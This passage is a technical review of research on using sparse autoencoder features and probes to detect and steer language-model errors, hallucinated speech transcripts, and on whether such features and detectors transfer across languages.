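Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when a predicting feature indicates a likely failure. Their error feature wouldn't help much, because only 70.3 percent of the programs it flags are wrong. Their other predicting feature would do better, because 103 of the 123 programs it leaves unflagged (84 percent) are wrong. Steering only those 123 would fix about four programs and break about three, a gain of roughly one program in 388.

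The steering feature for incorrect programs failed. At the chosen strength, about ten times that used for the other feature, the model wrote the digit 8 over and over, and most of the tokens that the feature promotes are variants of "eight". The search had evidently picked a feature for a number, with a separation score that could plausibly have arisen by chance. Removing the feature's direction from the weights fixed 2.2 percent of the failing programs, while removing an unrelated control feature fixed 5.5 percent. Disturbing the model in an irrelevant way can therefore fix as many programs as steering it toward correctness, which fixed 4.04 percent, although the two interventions differ.

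The largest effect came from removing the "correct" steering direction, which broke 83.6 percent of the working programs, compared with 19.0 percent for the control feature. The model then wrote comments or nothing instead of code. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for code generation, and the evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that the direction represents correctness. Their prompt ends with "# Solution:", which is a comment, so the model has to switch from commenting to coding. The feature mostly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. A feature that helps the model start a block of code would be active more often before working programs, because a model that never starts cannot succeed. Removing it would also break nearly all of those programs.

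Removing a feature that represented only correctness should leave programs that run but fail their tests. Researchers could check how many outputs are still valid Python after the removal. They could also ask the model for deliberately wrong programs, because a feature needed for writing any code would be needed for those too.

Steering also changed which parts of the prompt the model attended to. The feature for correct programs raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and the feature for incorrect programs lowered it by 12.7. Tahimic and Cheng infer that writing working code depends more on the tests than on the problem description. But they compared steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs that steered a control feature, and one of the two features also made the model repeat "8". Deleting the tests or the description from the prompt would check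 this more directly.

Finally, they applied the same features to the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, which solves 38.4 percent of the problems. The features detected errors with an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.762 for labeling every program incorrect. Steering fixed 2.93 percent of the failing programs, or about seven. Some of the effect carries over from the base model, where it was already small.

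### Error features in multiple-choice questions

A single benchmark and four features are a narrow basis for judging the method. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined the assistant versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, science, medicine and fact-checking. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In a multiple-choice question, the margin is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. This makes small effects measurable, because an intervention may change the margin without changing the answer.

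Classifiers that used up to 1,000 features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The choice of features seems to matter little. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes features linked to particular kinds of error, such as replacing one number or entity with another. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted its selection method to their models, the resulting classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen active features. Information about errors is apparently spread over so many features that a random 100 contain most of it, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that any one of them represents error.

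Nourbakhsh and colleagues also varied the layout of the prompts and the order of the answers. They then ranked every feature on four possible confounds: the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the question. They rejected any feature that ranked above the 80th percentile on at least one. Of the 711 features that the *HalluSAE* classifiers used, 95.5 percent failed, far more than the 59 percent that would fail if the four rankings were independent.

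After this filter, the researchers narrowed the features further by the effect each one's direction should have on the answer letters, which left 55 for the main interventions. They changed one feature at a time on the tokens of the question or the answer options, either setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it. This corrected 0.189 percent of the answers that were initially wrong, against 0.058 percent for random features. The difference is statistically significant, but about 41,000 interventions produced only 35 corrections and turned 36 right answers into wrong ones.

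The low rate is partly a result of the design, because the interventions both raised and lowered each feature, and at most one of the two can be expected to help. The selected features were also no more consistent than random ones in the direction of their effect when the researchers changed the prompt template or reordered the answers. This matters more than the low rate, because a feature that represented error itself should have an effect in the same direction whether the correct answer is labelled A or C.

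### Entity features in a larger model

Ferrando and colleagues had better results with features for known and unknown entities, which strongly affected whether Gemma 2 2B refused to answer. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times as large. The best feature separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814 (confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898). A logistic regression probe on raw activations reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and a difference-of-means probe reached 0.859. The two intervals overlap, and Vicentino treats the feature and the logistic regression probe as statistically indistinguishable. Detection therefore carries over to a much larger model, though the feature does no better than a probe.

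The causal result did not carry over, since steering with the single feature had no effect on when the model refused. Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3 percent of the SAE, and found an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating 200 random features. This passes the usual comparison with a random control, but the model was answering more often and the additional answers were made up. When Vicentino had Claude judge the answers about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent and correct ones had fallen from 8 percent to none.

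A random control can show that the selected features matter more than others, but researchers have to grade the outputs to see whether they matter in the intended way. At baseline, the model correctly answered only 8 percent of the questions about entities that counted as known. Whether the cause is a strict judge or hard questions, "known" in this experiment is a poor stand-in for "answers correctly".

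### A success with invented speech

Steering worked much better on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used public SAEs trained on the activations of Whisper's encoder, which processes the audio before a second part writes the text. They trained a classifier on a large set of recordings without speech to predict which ones would lead to invented text, and kept the features it weighted most heavily.

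Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of invented transcripts in the small version of Whisper from 72.63 to 14.11 percent by shifting 25 features in the last encoder layer. In the large version, shifting 10 features in each of two layers cut it from 86.88 to 27.33 percent. Steering the small model with a difference of means in raw activations reduced the rate to 40.60 percent at best, even when applied at three layers. On a collection of city sounds not used to select the features, steering with the SAE features cut the rate from 67 to under 9 percent. *AudioSAE* (2026), the source of the SAEs, reports a similar reduction in an earlier experiment, from 37 to 11 percent with 100 features.

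This contrast is cleaner than the one between working and failing programs because every recording has the same correct transcript, an empty one, while two failing programs may have nothing in common except that they fail. The model doesn't need to know what a drill sounds like to avoid transcribing it as speech. All the errors are of one kind, so a single shift toward "there is no speech here" can correct them all.

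Aparin and colleagues count a transcript as invented if it passes Whisper's own filter, which uses the model's estimate that a recording contains no speech and its average confidence in the text. They do not grade the text itself, so the labels are less clear-cut than the task. Steering may therefore work partly by making the filter more effective, which would still benefit users as long as the filter still lets real speech through.

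Steering mostly preserved the small model's accuracy in English. Its word error rate rose from 3.5 to 4.5 percent on clear recordings of people reading aloud, and from 9.6 to 12.4 percent on a second dataset. In Chinese, the character error rate rose much more, from 22 to 79 percent on one dataset and from 27 to 93 percent on another. Passing the activations through the SAE without steering was enough to raise these rates to an average of about 30 and 36 percent across layers. Aparin and colleagues think this happened because the SAE had not seen Chinese speech in training.

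A low rate of invented transcripts means little on its own. In one of their settings, steering at the first layer reduced the rate to 0.89 percent, but the English word error rate exceeded 100 percent, so the model was no longer transcribing speech usefully. They did not test random features or match the strength of their two kinds of steering, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage over raw activations comes from the features themselves.

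### Detecting an error without being able to repair it

Experiments with probes on raw activations suggest that the weak steering results for code aren't specific to SAEs. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a partly masked text over several steps. An error signal might be especially useful in such a model because it could appear while the program can still change.

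Comparing working and failing attempts at the same problem keeps the problem's difficulty constant. In this comparison, the probes' highest AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. The features that Tahimic and Cheng read at the end of the prompt would score exactly 0.5 on this test.

To rule out differences in style, Miglani and colleagues also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that still passed the tests with versions that did not. In the model DiffuCoder, the probe separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. This is better evidence of a representation related to correctness than any of the SAE results for code.

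The probes still added little to the information in the models' output probabilities. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple measure of the model's confidence scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right like most language models, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison includes only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe.

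Steering DiffuCoder toward the average activations of working programs lowered the share of programs that passed from 43.3 to 38.8 percent. Steering it in random directions of the same size left the share at 42.9 percent on average, while steering toward failing programs lowered it to 29.8 percent. In a second experiment with 30 problems, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered toward success and 5 when steered toward failure.

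Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair a program. One failing program needs a different boundary condition, another needs an extra line, and a third needs a different algorithm. The average difference between working and failing programs contains none of these specific repairs. Breaking a working program is much easier, because almost any large disturbance can do it. This would also explain why Tahimic and Cheng broke programs at a higher rate than they fixed them.

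Timing can be another obstacle. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that is active just before the model makes up a number or a time, and changing its activation alters what the model writes. A feature in Llama 2 13B becomes active only during or after a made-up detail. This feature may detect such errors very well, but the model has already made the error by the time it is active.

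### SAE features against simpler directions

If a probe detects errors as well as SAE features do, researchers need another reason to use an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has the broadest comparison, covering 113 classification tasks on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Few of the tasks concern correctness, but some are hard, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the paper compares a classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean differences to five ordinary methods applied to raw activations.

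The SAE classifiers did better on 2.2 percent of the tasks. The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because classifiers that use a few meaningful features should overfit less, but they found no advantage on average in any of these cases. When the classifiers used each feature's highest activation over all tokens instead of its activation at the last one, they did better on 19.6 percent of the tasks. Much of that gain came from comparing them with a weak baseline that still used only the last token. Against probes that could also use all tokens, the figure was 8.7 percent.

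A better prompt is often the relevant alternative to steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. They tested steering toward chosen concepts. Steering toward correct answers is harder, because neither steering nor a prompt that says "be correct" supplies missing knowledge.

Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B also suggest that models don't respond to SAE directions in any special way. The activations of English prompts had to move much further along SAE features than toward the average for Mandarin prompts before the shift affected later layers, and most of the SAE features behaved like random directions. The comparison somewhat favours the shift toward the Mandarin average, which combines everything that distinguishes the two languages, while a single feature captures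 only one part of it. But if a model responds no more to an SAE feature than to a random direction, a weak steering result is little evidence about whether the model represents correctness somewhere else.

SAE features offer a way to see what a detector relies on. In one of the tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation. The researchers then discovered that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also have found this by checking which tokens an ordinary probe responded to most, but existing tools make that check easier for SAE features.

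In one case, a single feature was also less misled by bad labels. A well-known dataset marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of its labels. On those sentences, one feature that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Unlike a probe, a feature that existed before anyone labelled the data has little opportunity to learn the mistakes in the labels. This result comes from only one dataset, but the same advantage could matter for correctness, where graders also mislabel some answers.

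## Whether the same features are active in different languages

The experiments described so far mostly used one language. A feature selected in English can flag errors in Swahili only if it is also active on Swahili text, so a natural first step is to measure how much the active features in two languages overlap. Research on this overlap has covered meaning, grammar and translation, but not correctness.

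### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two texts, it is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English sentence activates features 3, 8, 12, 20 and 31, and its Swahili translation activates 8, 12, 20, 44 and 57. Three features are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so $J = 3/7 = 0.43$. An unrelated Swahili sentence activates 8, 44, 57, 60 and 71. It shares only feature 8 with the English sentence, so $J = 1/9 = 0.11$.

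Unrelated text in the two languages is a better baseline for feature overlap than random sets of features. Two sets of five features drawn at random from 16,384 would almost never share a feature, but some features are active far more often than others. Feature 8, for example, might be active at every full stop. Researchers also use parallel texts, which are translations of the same sentences, so that a difference in topic doesn't lower the overlap.

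Some studies instead report the shared fraction, which is 3/5 in the example. For sets of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of $J$ corresponds to a shared fraction of $2J/(1+J)$, so the same overlap looks larger as a shared fraction.

Researchers can also measure overlap between the features they select in each language, which can differ a lot from overlap in activity. Suppose a feature is active on 40 percent of correct and 20 percent of incorrect answers in English, but on 30 percent of both in Swahili. It is about equally active in the two languages, but its separation score is 0.20 in English and zero in Swahili.

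### Meaning across languages and scripts

Serbian is useful for studying feature overlap because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without changing the words. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each text in every layer of Gemma 3 27B.

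| Texts compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

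The SAEs had between 10 and 20 active features per token. With 15 features in each set, an overlap of 0.39 corresponds to about eight shared features, and the 0.13 for unrelated sentences corresponds to three or four. Shared meaning therefore accounts for four or five of the eight. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reached 0.57. Karne found a similar pattern in smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

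Researchers usually learn what a feature represents from a label that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Karne tested whether features with labels about content were active on the same content in other forms. The test included only features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 53 of 62, these features were inactive on 7.3 percent of the English paraphrases and 30.1 percent of the Serbian versions. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

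The factor of four comes from the layer with the widest gap. At layer 16, the rates were 14.8 and 21.0 percent. The selection also favours English and Russian, so Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. At layer 53, the features missed 25.6 percent of the Latin versions and 34.6 percent of the Cyrillic ones, although the two differ only in their letters. Karne suggests this reflects scarce training text. Serbian accounts for less than 0.3 percent of pages in a large web crawl, and most of it is probably in Latin script.

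The results barely changed when Karne included features whose labels did not describe content. The problem therefore seems to be that the features cover languages unevenly and their labels do not indicate this. When an expected feature is inactive, a more general one may be active in its place, so the inactivity does not prove that the model fails to represent the content. Karne did not examine this possibility.

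### Grammatical features shared by many languages

The same features could be active in two languages without the model using them in the same way, so some researchers also intervene on them. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied concepts such as plural number, past tense and grammatical gender in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model that Cohere built for 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the raw activations of a middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the probe and kept the 32 most influential.

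The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50 percent, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 features in common. One feature was on the gender list in all 15 languages that mark gender. Lists for different concepts overlapped by 13.9 percent on average, so much of the overlap between languages is specific to the concept. The overlap between singular number and masculine gender was 40.6 percent, probably because many words mark both at once.

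When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, the probes' performance in Llama 3 fell to 61 percent on average, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 percent. The probes clearly depend on shared features, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the researchers chose the features for their influence on these same probes.

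They also changed single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation as intended, and usually left the other concepts unchanged. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and the right strength depended on the concept and the language. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

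### Features tied to one language

Other features are active mainly in one language. To find them, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each feature in Llama 3.2 1B was active in 15 languages. They divided the rates by their sum to get proportions $p_k$ and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

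which is low when one language dominates. A feature that is active on 30 percent of French tokens, 5 percent of Spanish and 5 percent of German has proportions of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and an entropy of 0.74. Equal rates in the three languages would give 1.10.

They found 540 language-specific features among about two million. To count, a feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in its language, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half of its highest rate. A feature could therefore count as specific to one language and still be active in others. For example, one classed as Turkish was also active on verb endings in Romance languages. The 10 percent threshold also excludes features for rarer properties of a language, so there may be many more language-specific features.

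Suppressing one language's features mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. Most of these features are in the middle and late layers, whereas features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers. The overlap Karne found between Serbian and Russian also declined in the second half of the network.

Researchers can mistake language-specific features for correctness features when they pool languages that the model handles well with ones it handles badly. The risk is probably greatest in the middle and late layers, where Andrylie and colleagues found most of the language-specific features.

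### Training sparse autoencoders on several languages

An SAE trained only on English might lack features that matter in other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages. Both sets had the same architecture and number of training steps. The researchers then asked the model in one language to translate an English sentence, and steered it to write the translation in another.

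The table gives results for one well-performing layer in each model. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

| Model and layer | SAE training text | Output in the intended language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English | 52.2% | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 73.3 |
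| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | English | 60.9% | 71.6 |

The researchers conclude that multilingual SAEs consistently do better, but the gains are small, and in Llama the English SAEs were better at producing the intended language. Short training may partly explain these results, because the settings imply that each SAE processed about 123 million tokens, although the researchers had prepared 2.1 billion. The experiment concerns control of the output language, so it doesn't show whether multilingual training makes the same features active in more languages.

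Brinkmann and colleagues found multilingual features with SAEs trained on mostly English text. Training on English can still cause problems, as with the speech model Whisper, where passing Chinese speech through an SAE sharply raised the error rate. Researchers can check for such problems by measuring the reconstruction error in each language before they compare features. Otherwise, a low overlap might only mean that the SAE works poorly for one of the languages.

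### Translation features that recur without having much effect

Translation provides the most direct test of whether overlap indicates a shared function. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported features in Gemma 2 2B that help the model begin a translation instead of, for example, commenting on the text. They found these features using English-to-Chinese examples. Amplifying one of them raised the COMET score for that pair from 73.6 to 78.0. It also improved translation into Japanese, Russian and Arabic, though all the source sentences were in English.

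Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, repeated the search in other languages, using the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They had 960 examples and used 98 of them to find features, in three stages:

1. They recorded which features were active just before the source text, at the name of the target language and at the end of the translation. At each position, they considered features that were active in more than 60 percent of cases with an average activation above 10, and kept the 50 with the highest averages.
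2. They set each feature to zero and recorded how the activations at the last token changed. They kept a feature if at least 95 percent of the variation in these changes lay along a single direction.
3. They removed or doubled each remaining feature at the last token of the prompt while the model translated the other 862 examples, and measured the change in COMET.

The second stage may be less demanding than it sounds, because a feature's immediate contribution to the activations always lies along its own direction, whatever the feature represents. A consistent direction is therefore weak evidence that the feature has a useful function.

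Nguyen and colleagues ran the first two stages in four settings, one of which involved no English at all.

| Translation | Language of the instruction | Features in Gemma 2 | Features in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Found in all four settings | | 22 | 22 |

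In each model, about half of the features from the English-to-Chinese setting recurred in all the other settings. (The matching totals of 22 are a coincidence.) This overlap alone would suggest that much of the mechanism for translation is independent of language.

The third stage gave different results. A feature that starts translations should raise the COMET score when doubled and lower it when removed. In Gemma 2, only feature 5717 in layer 10 did this in all four settings. In Gemma 3, Nguyen and colleagues singled out feature 2456 in layer 20. The table compares these two with three other recurring features.

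| Feature | Change in COMET when doubled | Change in COMET when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, feature 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, feature 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, feature 2024 | −0.62 to −0.08 | +0.28 to +0.63 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, feature 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, feature 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

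Feature 273 in Gemma 3 shows why it is important to test both removing and amplifying a feature. Removing it damages translation far more than removing feature 2456 does, but doubling it also does damage, so the model may use it for something more basic than translation. An ablation test alone would make it look like the most important translation feature.

The researchers then tested the two successful features in 23 settings: the original four and 19 others that also involved Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 raised COMET in all 23, by between 1.00 and 7.46 points, and removing it lowered COMET in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling feature 2456 gave a statistically significant improvement in 19 settings, and removing it harmed translation in 22. The exception was translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction, where neither intervention had a significant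 effect. Gemma 3 gained at most 2.50 points, perhaps because it already translated better.

The features mainly affect whether the model translates at all. When Gemma 2 translated from English to Chinese, 35.6 percent of its outputs were not recognisably in Chinese. Doubling feature 5717 reduced this to 21.9 percent, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9 percent. Doubling the feature made little difference to how well the model summarised text or found names in it, so doing so doesn't seem to improve the model's general command of other languages.

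Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied two small models, searched for features in only three languages, and relied mostly on COMET, which may miss some aspects of translation quality. Their four settings can't fully separate the language of the instruction from the direction of translation. They also changed one feature at a time, so features with little effect on their own might matter together.

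The results for Gemma 3 make a joint effect plausible. Besides feature 2456, six of the 22 features raised COMET in all four settings when doubled and lowered it in all four when removed, though mostly by less than a point. Some of these small changes may be noise, and the tests are not independent because they use the same examples. But the pattern fits a function spread over several features better than one controlled by a single feature. Gemma 2 has no such group, and its feature 5717 stands out much more clearly.

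Neither of the two features that Wu and colleagues highlighted is among the 42 that Nguyen and colleagues found in the English-to-Chinese setting. But the two studies may have used SAEs from different parts of the network, in which case the same feature number would refer to different features in each study.

### Swapping shared features between languages

A feature that is active in two languages and affects the output in both might still carry different information in each. In the workshop paper *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this by swapping feature activations between languages. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The SAEs kept the 128 most active features for each token.

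To swap activations from German into English, for example, they took the two solutions to the same problem and found the features active in both. They replaced the English activations of those features with the German ones, left everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions for the next token stay the same and grows as they change. The score for each layer was

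$$\frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}}$$

where the first term is the average effect of swaps between languages, the second is the average for control swaps within a language, and $\overline{|S|}$ is the average number of shared features. A lower score means that the features are more interchangeable.

The overlap varied widely between models. The shared fraction was 87 to 96 percent in Gemma 3 4B but only 4 to 6 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose from 11–16 percent in the earliest layers studied to more than 50 percent in the last. Despite the high overlap in Gemma, its features could not be exchanged freely. At layer 15, where 96.5 percent of the features were shared, swapping them changed the model's top choice for the next token 63 percent of the time. Evidently, the same features can be active at different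 strengths in two languages, and the difference can affect the output.

The overlap in Gemma also has little to do with the maths problem. Even different problems shared about 90 percent of their features. In a check at one layer, activations from a different problem disrupted the output slightly less than activations from the same problem. This is why any overlap needs to be compared with the overlap for unrelated text. Raw figures from different studies are also hard to compare. A shared fraction of 90 percent corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.82, twice what Karne found between English and Russian paraphrases, but Karne used a larger Gemma 3 model, other SAEs and other texts.

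Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of SAE, the geometry-invariant SAE, to increase the overlap deliberately. For each activation $i$, they added the loss

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

to the reconstruction error. Here $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem, in any language, and $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the SAE features of activations $i$ and $j$ are. The loss falls when solutions to the same problem have similar features and solutions to different problems do not.

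This training increased a standard measure of geometric similarity between languages in nearly every layer, but it made features more interchangeable in only 39 of 78 layers. Features became more interchangeable in all 25 Qwen layers, 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and none of the 16 in Gemma. Some of the largest increases in similarity were in Llama.

Even for Qwen, the new SAE increased the total divergence in six of the 25 layers and reduced it in the other 19. The score can fall while the total rises because it divides the total by the number of shared features. At layer 17 of Qwen3 1.7B, the new SAE reduced the divergence per feature from 0.046 to 0.029 but increased the number of shared features from about 19 to 47, so the total rose from about 0.88 to 1.36.

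### What this means for correctness features

None of these studies selected features for correctness. Nguyen and colleagues looked for features that are often active during translation, whether the translation is good or bad. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages, so their data contain no wrong answers. The features most consistently shared across languages in their study included ones for punctuation at the end of the reasoning and for phrases that introduce the answer. Such features don't represent accuracy, but they could still separate correct from incorrect outputs in several languages if wrong answers more often lack a clear ending.

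In the translation results, feature 5717 improves COMET scores largely by getting the model to attempt the task. An English correctness feature might improve scores in other languages in the same way, just as the feature that Tahimic and Cheng steered may help Gemma 2 start writing code. Researchers could check by counting how often the model attempts the task and comparing accuracy among those attempts.

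For correctness, the overlap between the features that researchers select in each language is more relevant, and it should be compared with a baseline and a ceiling. Shuffling the correct and incorrect labels within each language gives the baseline. Selecting features separately on two halves of the English data gives an approximate ceiling, because sampling error alone makes the two lists differ. If the two English halves share eight of their top 20 features, then an overlap of six between English and Swahili is high.

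Karne's results also suggest that an English error feature may be inactive on many errors in a language with little training text, so its inactivity there would not show that an answer is correct. But low overlap does not rule out transfer, since toxicity detectors can work well in a second language even when the features selected in the two languages mostly differ.

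## Detecting errors in a language the detector was not built on

A direct test of transfer takes a detector built in one language and applies it, unchanged, to another:

1. Researchers have the model answer questions in the source language and grade the answers.
2. They select features or train a classifier on these answers, and choose the layer, the scaling and the threshold.
3. They freeze the detector, including all of those choices.
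4. They have the model answer questions in the target language, grade the answers, and score them with the frozen detector.
5. They build a second detector in the target language and compare the two on the same held-out answers.

The second detector, built on the target language, helps show whether a low score means that the signal doesn't transfer or that it is weak in that language anyway. Suppose an English detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on Swahili answers. If a Swahili detector reaches 0.72, nearly all of the signal transfers. If it reaches 0.90, the English detector has only half of the Swahili detector's advantage over guessing, since (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5.

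A detector's threshold can fail in a new language even when its ranking of answers transfers. Suppose an error feature has an average activation of 3 on wrong English answers and 1 on right ones, so researchers set the threshold at 2. In Swahili the same feature is half as active, with averages of 1.5 and 0.5. It still ranks wrong answers above right ones, so the AUROC may hardly change, but the detector now flags very few errors. Researchers can correct this by rescaling the activations in each language, but this requires a batch of Swahili outputs, so the detector is no longer built from English data alone.

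### Toxic text

Toxicity detection is the best-documented case of SAE features transferring between languages. Gallifant and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on the features of Gemma 2 9B, using texts labelled as toxic or harmless. The table compares classifiers trained on English with those trained on the target language. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity between the 20 most important features in English and in the target language.

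| Target language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on target language | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

The assistant version of the model gave similar results, with transfer scores from 0.599 for Chinese to 0.903 for Russian. Transfer works well for Russian but poorly for Chinese. If half of the texts are toxic and the scores are averages over the two classes, random guessing would give about 0.5. More English data would probably not close the gaps, because they stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller samples.

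An overlap of 0.237 means that about eight of the 20 top features are the same, and 0.061 means about two. A detector can work well in Russian even when most of the top features differ, because these classifiers use every feature of the SAE, at least 16,000 of them, and the top 20 account for only part of what they have learned. Logistic regression can also give a large weight to one feature in English and to a near-duplicate in Russian. It is hard to say how low 0.237 is without the overlap between two halves of the English data for comparison.

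In both versions of the model, the four languages rank in the same order by overlap as by transfer. This is consistent with shared features carrying the signal, but four languages are too few to establish it.

The Qwen-Scope team also tested toxicity features across languages and found that transfer weakens with linguistic distance. In Gallifant and colleagues' results, Chinese fits this pattern but German doesn't. German is the closest of the four languages to English, yet English classifiers do worse on it than on Spanish or Russian. The German texts may contain different kinds of toxicity from the English ones. Translating the texts into English changed no transfer score by more than 0.003, though it should have helped if language were the main obstacle. Either the datasets differ in ways that have little to do with language, or the translations softened the insults.

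SAE features and raw activations had nearly equal average F1 scores in the multilingual tests by Gallifant and colleagues, although they conclude that SAE features perform better. For the base model, SAE features scored 0.759, 0.794 and 0.766 at the three layers tested, and raw activations scored 0.772, 0.792 and 0.765. Classifiers restricted to the ten features with the largest mean differences scored 0.72, 0.76 and 0.79. Ten features, few enough for a person to read, therefore do about as well as the full set, which is a better argument for using an SAE than a small gain in F1.

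### Why correctness is a harder case

Toxicity is a property of the text, so a detector can often recognise an insult from the words alone, and an insult usually remains one in translation. Whether a statement is correct also depends on the facts. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ only in the name of a city, so to separate them, a detector needs activations that reflect which city is the capital.

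Translating a toxic text seldom changes its label, but a question can be discordant, meaning that the model answers it correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

A detector of grammatical errors needs no knowledge of the world to find the mistake in "she go home", but that mistake depends on an English rule. Mandarin verbs don't change with the subject, so the same mistake cannot occur there. A detector trained on English would work in Mandarin only if it responded to broken grammatical rules in general. Even then, its success would be evidence of a shared signal for grammaticality, not for truth, because a grammatical sentence can be false.

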